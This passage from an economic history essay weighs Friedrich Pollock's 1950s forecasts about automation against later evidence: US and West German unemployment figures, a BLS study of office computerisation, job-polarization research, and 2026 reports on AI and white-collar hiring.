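Schwarz counts Pollock among the Marxist-trained thinkers who looked for signs of a revolution that might lead beyond capitalism. That is a fair reason to be wary of Pollock's wording, but his arguments about displacement and new jobs don't depend on that wording. The engineers could be selective too. They treated the American subcommittee's report as evidence against the fear of mass unemployment, although the subcommittee had written that the problems of automation were "by no means negligible nor settled".

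## Where the two sides parted and what the evidence shows

In August 1957 the American economy entered the kind of recession the congressional subcommittee had warned about. Unemployment reached 6.8 percent in 1958 and stayed above 5 percent every year until 1965. By the time Pollock revised his book for the 1964 edition, the most automated country in the world had seen several years of high unemployment, so his talk of a growing army of unemployed was more reasonable than it sounds now.

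### Total employment

The table gives official unemployment rates in percent. The two columns are not strictly comparable because American statisticians asked a sample of households who was looking for work, while the West German authorities counted people registered at a labour office.

| Year | United States | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 1958 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 1961 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
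| 1963 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

Total employment in the United States rose from about 64 million in 1956 to about 78 million in 1969, and West German firms were so short of workers in the early 1960s that they recruited abroad. The dispute is about the American figures between 1958 and 1964.

The economist Ben Seligman, writing in Commentary in 1964, cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technological advance had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. That is about 1 percent of factory jobs a year. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the displaced workers found other work. The 1953 baseline is also high, because factories were still producing for the Korean War.

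Those who denied that automation destroyed jobs pointed to a rise of 4.3 million in employment outside farming between 1957 and 1963. Seligman responded by using a table from the government report they were quoting to break down the increase by source. The job numbers below are calculated from his percentages.

| Source of the new jobs | Share of the increase | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local government | 46 percent | 1,980,000 |
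| Government purchases from firms | 19 percent | 820,000 |
| Nonprofit institutions | 16 percent | 690,000 |
| Part-time jobs from private demand | 14 percent | 600,000 |
| Full-time jobs from private demand | 5 percent | 215,000 |

Private demand added about 36,000 full-time jobs a year, while the labour force grew by some 800,000 a year. The last row is a net figure, in which losses in mining and on the railways offset much of the hiring in growing industries. Even so, the breakdown weakens the case made by Ralph Cordiner and Benjamin Fairless, who had credited machines and markets with creating the jobs. It weakens the subcommittee's case less, because the subcommittee had asked the government to keep the economy prosperous. Pollock had forecast what would happen if governments left automation to the market.

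Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. According to economist Wassily Leontief's review of its report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, the commission's main finding was that if total demand stayed high enough, the only technological unemployment left would be among people unable or unwilling to move from declining occupations to growing ones. The commission wanted the government to manage demand through taxes and spending and to help workers move. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would pay families whose income fell below a fixed minimum. Reuther and two other union members regretted that the report did not call explicitly for economic planning.

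By the time the report came out, unemployment was below 4 percent, which seemed to settle the matter. But Leontief complained that the members had reached agreement by leaving out the hardest questions, including how to stop extra government spending from turning into higher wages and prices. His concern was justified. The spending reduced unemployment, but it also raised inflation. American consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965 and by more than 5 percent in 1969.

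### Clerical work

The best early evidence on office computers comes from *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of twenty large American offices that installed computers between 1954 and 1956. Each system cost more than $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent, and the twenty offices accounted for over half of the companies then using such machines on a large scale for clerical work. Investigators tracked everyone in the units whose work moved to the computer, from six months before its installation until a year after. They had usable records for 2,808 people in 18 of the offices.

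| What happened to them | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same position | 1,498 | 53 percent |
| Took a new position in the same unit | 552 | 20 percent |
| Moved to another unit | 279 | 10 percent |
| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 2 percent |
| Quit | 328 | 12 percent |
| Retired, died or took leave | 77 | 3 percent |
| Lost their jobs through discharge | 13 | 0.5 percent |
| Lost their jobs through layoff | 9 | 0.3 percent |

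Employment in these units fell by about 25 percent, or roughly 700 jobs, but the offices laid off only nine people. They limited layoffs by planning almost three years ahead, leaving vacancies open and reassigning staff. Many of those who quit were young women who, Weinberg presumed, left to become housewives. Cordiner's claim that turnover absorbs automation describes these offices very well. The objection to his claim also applies, because the people who lost out were those the offices would otherwise have hired. They don't appear in a study of existing employees.

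Weinberg tried to get at this by looking at whole offices. At 17 of them, total employment grew by an average of 7 percent between December 1953 and December 1957, while clerical employment in the country grew by 15 percent. It is tempting to put the gap down to the computer, but the sizes don't match. The affected units made up only about 5 percent of an office's staff, and a 25 percent cut there reduces total employment by a little over 1 percent. The gap is 8 percentage points. Most of it must have other causes, such as older punched-card machines or the slower growth of these particular companies. (Eight of the twenty computers also arrived only in 1956, in the second half of the period.)

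A more serious limitation is that the evidence dates from a time when business was good. Weinberg warned of this, and also that he had no control group and that nobody knew whether enough people would quit in a recession to make layoffs unnecessary. One company's experience suggests they might not. Its business contracted, and at the end of 1958 it laid off some of the employees whose work the computer had taken over.

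The federal government had a similar experience on a larger scale. Daniel Bell, a sociologist who sat on the automation commission, reported in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 on a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies. Over three years computers displaced 1,628 of them, and no more than 2 percent of those, or about 33 people, lost their jobs. Bell explained that the government was growing fast, and that an expanding employer can find other work for the people its machines displace.

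Clerical work as a whole kept growing for another two decades. It employed 1 American worker in 20 in 1910 and 1 in 8 in 1950. By February 1960 it employed 9.6 million people, about 1 in 7. The share peaked at close to a fifth around 1980, then fell to roughly a tenth in the 2020s, although changes in how occupations are classified account for part of the drop. About 16 million Americans still do office and administrative support work. Anyone who read Pollock in 1956 and expected clerks to become scarce would have waited about 25 years for their share of employment to start falling.

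### Skills and the shrinking middle

Data from the same twenty offices give some support to Pollock's forecast of a small trained group and a large unskilled one. The new computer units employed 915 people, only 52 of whom came from the units whose work the machines had taken over. The typical programming recruit was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education. The offices chose few women or older workers, partly because employers assumed older people would not adapt.

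But of the 2,372 remaining clerks whose grades Weinberg could compare, 31 percent had moved up within the eighteen months and 1.4 percent had moved down. Some of those promoted would have moved up anyway. The average grade in the affected units also rose because the offices abolished low-paid jobs as they fell vacant, which did not make anyone's work more skilled. In West Germany, the sociologist Otto Neuloh found in 1966 that automation made some clerical work less skilled and some more skilled, according to Lühr and Kämpf (2024) in *KI und der Wandel von Angestelltenarbeit*.

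Over a longer period, economists have found a pattern that looks much more like Pollock's picture. In *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons sorted occupations in 16 Western European countries by pay and followed them from 1993 to 2010. The middle group shrank from about 47 to 37 percent of employment, while the low-paid group grew from about 22 to 25 percent and the high-paid group from 32 to 37 percent.

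The usual explanation comes from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people at tasks that follow explicit rules. Bookkeepers and machine operators did many such tasks and earned middling wages. Cleaners and care workers earned less, but nobody could write a program to make a bed or calm a patient, and the same was true of much managerial and professional work.

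Pollock had the core of this explanation in 1956, when he argued that much mental work needs only decisions that follow fixed rules. He also expected displaced people to end up in services. But he was wrong to think that the number of people whom the economy could not easily replace would keep shrinking. Instead, the best-paid occupations increased their share of total employment more than the worst-paid did. By 2010 the top group in Europe was about as large as the middle and included more than a third of workers, so society there did not resemble ancient Egypt, though it may have been very unequal.

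The pattern may also have been temporary. David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers, in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), found that American employment had stopped polarizing. High-paid work was still growing, but low-paid service jobs had stopped growing and retail sales jobs had fallen by about a quarter in a decade. The McKinsey consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, in *Workforce in motion* (2026), expect a similar trend over the next ten years. They project that about 60 percent of the growing employment will be in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs and more than 70 percent of the declining employment will be in the worst-paid two-fifths.

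This forecast could easily be wrong. The consultants estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change occupation, and that only one worker in seven could do so with little or no retraining. If they are right, the problem is more that many office and shop workers cannot get into the jobs on offer than that there are too few jobs. Unless those workers are retrained, the result would be structural unemployment of the kind Pollock feared.

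### Technology or slow growth

Even where jobs did disappear, automation was not necessarily the cause. In the mid-1960s, Bell and Seligman started from the same arithmetic. If 70 million people each produce 3 percent more a year, the economy needs the equivalent of about 2 million extra jobs just to keep them all busy, and more for people entering the labour force. Bell estimated that the economy had to grow 4.5 percent a year to stop unemployment from rising, and it had grown that fast in only three of the previous eight years.

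Seligman blamed unemployment on automation, which he said raised productivity faster than sales could grow. He did not think more spending would help, because the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs, and he compared the tax cut of 1964 to lighting a match in Antarctica. Bell blamed unemployment on slow economic growth, for which he held the Eisenhower administration's policies responsible. National output had risen by 3.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1957 but only by 3.1 percent from 1957 to 1962. He also denied that technological change had sped up very much. Output per hour had grown by 2 percent a year before 1947 and 3 percent afterwards, but the largest gains were in farming, as surplus workers left for the factories. In manufacturing, the figure was 2.5 percent.

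Solow looked for direct signs of a mismatch. If automation were making unskilled workers unemployable, their unemployment should have risen faster than other people's, and some regions should have fallen behind. He found that the gap between regions did not widen from 1950 to 1960, and that the unemployed were spread across occupations and industries much as they had been ten years earlier.

Later events favour Bell and Solow. The number of computers in the United States rose from about 2,000 in early 1959 to 20,000 in 1963 and kept climbing, yet unemployment fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. Bell reported in 1965 that Detroit, where Pollock had found so many of his examples, had less unemployment than the country as a whole because people were buying cars again. The Vietnam War complicates this evidence because it raised government spending and took hundreds of thousands of young men out of the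 labour market. But neither effect would have taught dismissed machinists a new trade. If skills had been the main obstacle, the extra spending should have driven up engineers' wages and left the machinists out of work.

The Marxist writer Paul Mattick examined the same unemployment in *The Economics of Cybernation* (1962). He accepted that workers were losing jobs to automation, but argued that they might be failing to find others because firms were adding too little new plant. Sixteen million Americans had been out of work in the Depression without any automation. Mattick distinguished replacing equipment from adding to it. A firm that uses its depreciation fund to replace old machines with automatic ones produces more with the same plant or fewer people. Only investment beyond replacement creates additional jobs, and Mattick saw no significant expansion of American capital after 1955.

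His best evidence came from Europe. Renault had automated more intensively than any other car maker in Europe and employed three times as many people as before. As automation proceeded, the labour force was growing in Western Europe as a whole and declining in the United States.

Mattick's and Pollock's explanations overlap, which makes it harder to choose between them. Mattick noted that American industry was running almost 20 percent below capacity. He took this as a sign that investment was no longer profitable, whereas Pollock would have said that automatic plants had created the idle capacity. The Renault case favours Mattick, because the same kind of machinery was accompanied by very different results in a growing market. But Mattick also expected American unemployment to keep growing, and it began to fall almost at once.

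In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2019), the sociologist Aaron Benanav revives the argument from slow growth for the present century. He agrees with the automation theorists that there are too few good jobs, but he attributes the shortage to ordinary technical change in a stagnating economy. Between 1970 and 2017, the share of workers in manufacturing fell from 22 to 8 percent in the United States and from 30 to 8 percent in Britain. Benanav points out that up to the 1960s, factory employment had grown fastest in the industries with the fastest technical progress, because their prices fell and their sales rose sharply. Once sales grew more slowly than output per worker, the same progress reduced the number of jobs.

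If a leap in technology were responsible for the shortage of work, productivity should be growing faster than before. A review of Benanav's later book, *Automation and the Future of Work*, cites his figures showing that productivity growth has fallen to about a fifth of its early 1970s rate in Japan and about half in Germany. This is strong evidence against a sudden wave of automation before 2019. Technology is still relevant, because jobs disappear whenever productivity grows faster than output, and one can always describe that gap as fast productivity growth or slow output growth. Benanav also expects the shortage of work to appear mainly as underemployment, in bad or insecure jobs, since few people can afford to stay unemployed for long. An unemployment rate of 4 percent would then be little evidence that Pollock's displaced workers had found good jobs.

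Leontief raised a deeper objection to relying on growth to create jobs. The United States had about twenty million horses in 1910, and their number had been rising for as long as anyone had counted. A commission on the future of horses, he wrote, could have used that record to predict steady employment for them. The car, the lorry and the tractor then replaced them, and no amount of extra spending could have saved their jobs, because machines did the same work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can learn new kinds of work, vote and own shares. But the analogy does show that more demand creates jobs for people only while they can do some work better or more cheaply than machines, and in the 1960s there was plenty of such work.

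### Knowledge work and AI

Artificial intelligence has brought Pollock some new readers. Peter Schulz, writing in *Mythos der Maschine?* (2024), an issue of the German critical social science journal PROKLA, took *Automation* as the starting point for an article on AI as the automation of knowledge work. The extension is natural, since Pollock had already argued that a computer need not think to replace people whose work follows rules. Language models go further than the machines he described, because they can summarize a contract or write a program without anyone having spelled out the rules. This exposes to automation some of the well-paid occupations that grew while middle-paid ones shrank.

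The American evidence from 2026 resembles Weinberg's offices more than the mass dismissals of the Depression. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US which finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, and the researchers say that the missing workers were never hired. They name AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing also gives some reason for caution about AI's role, because Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak in core white-collar industries to November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released and too early for it to have affected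 hiring. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.
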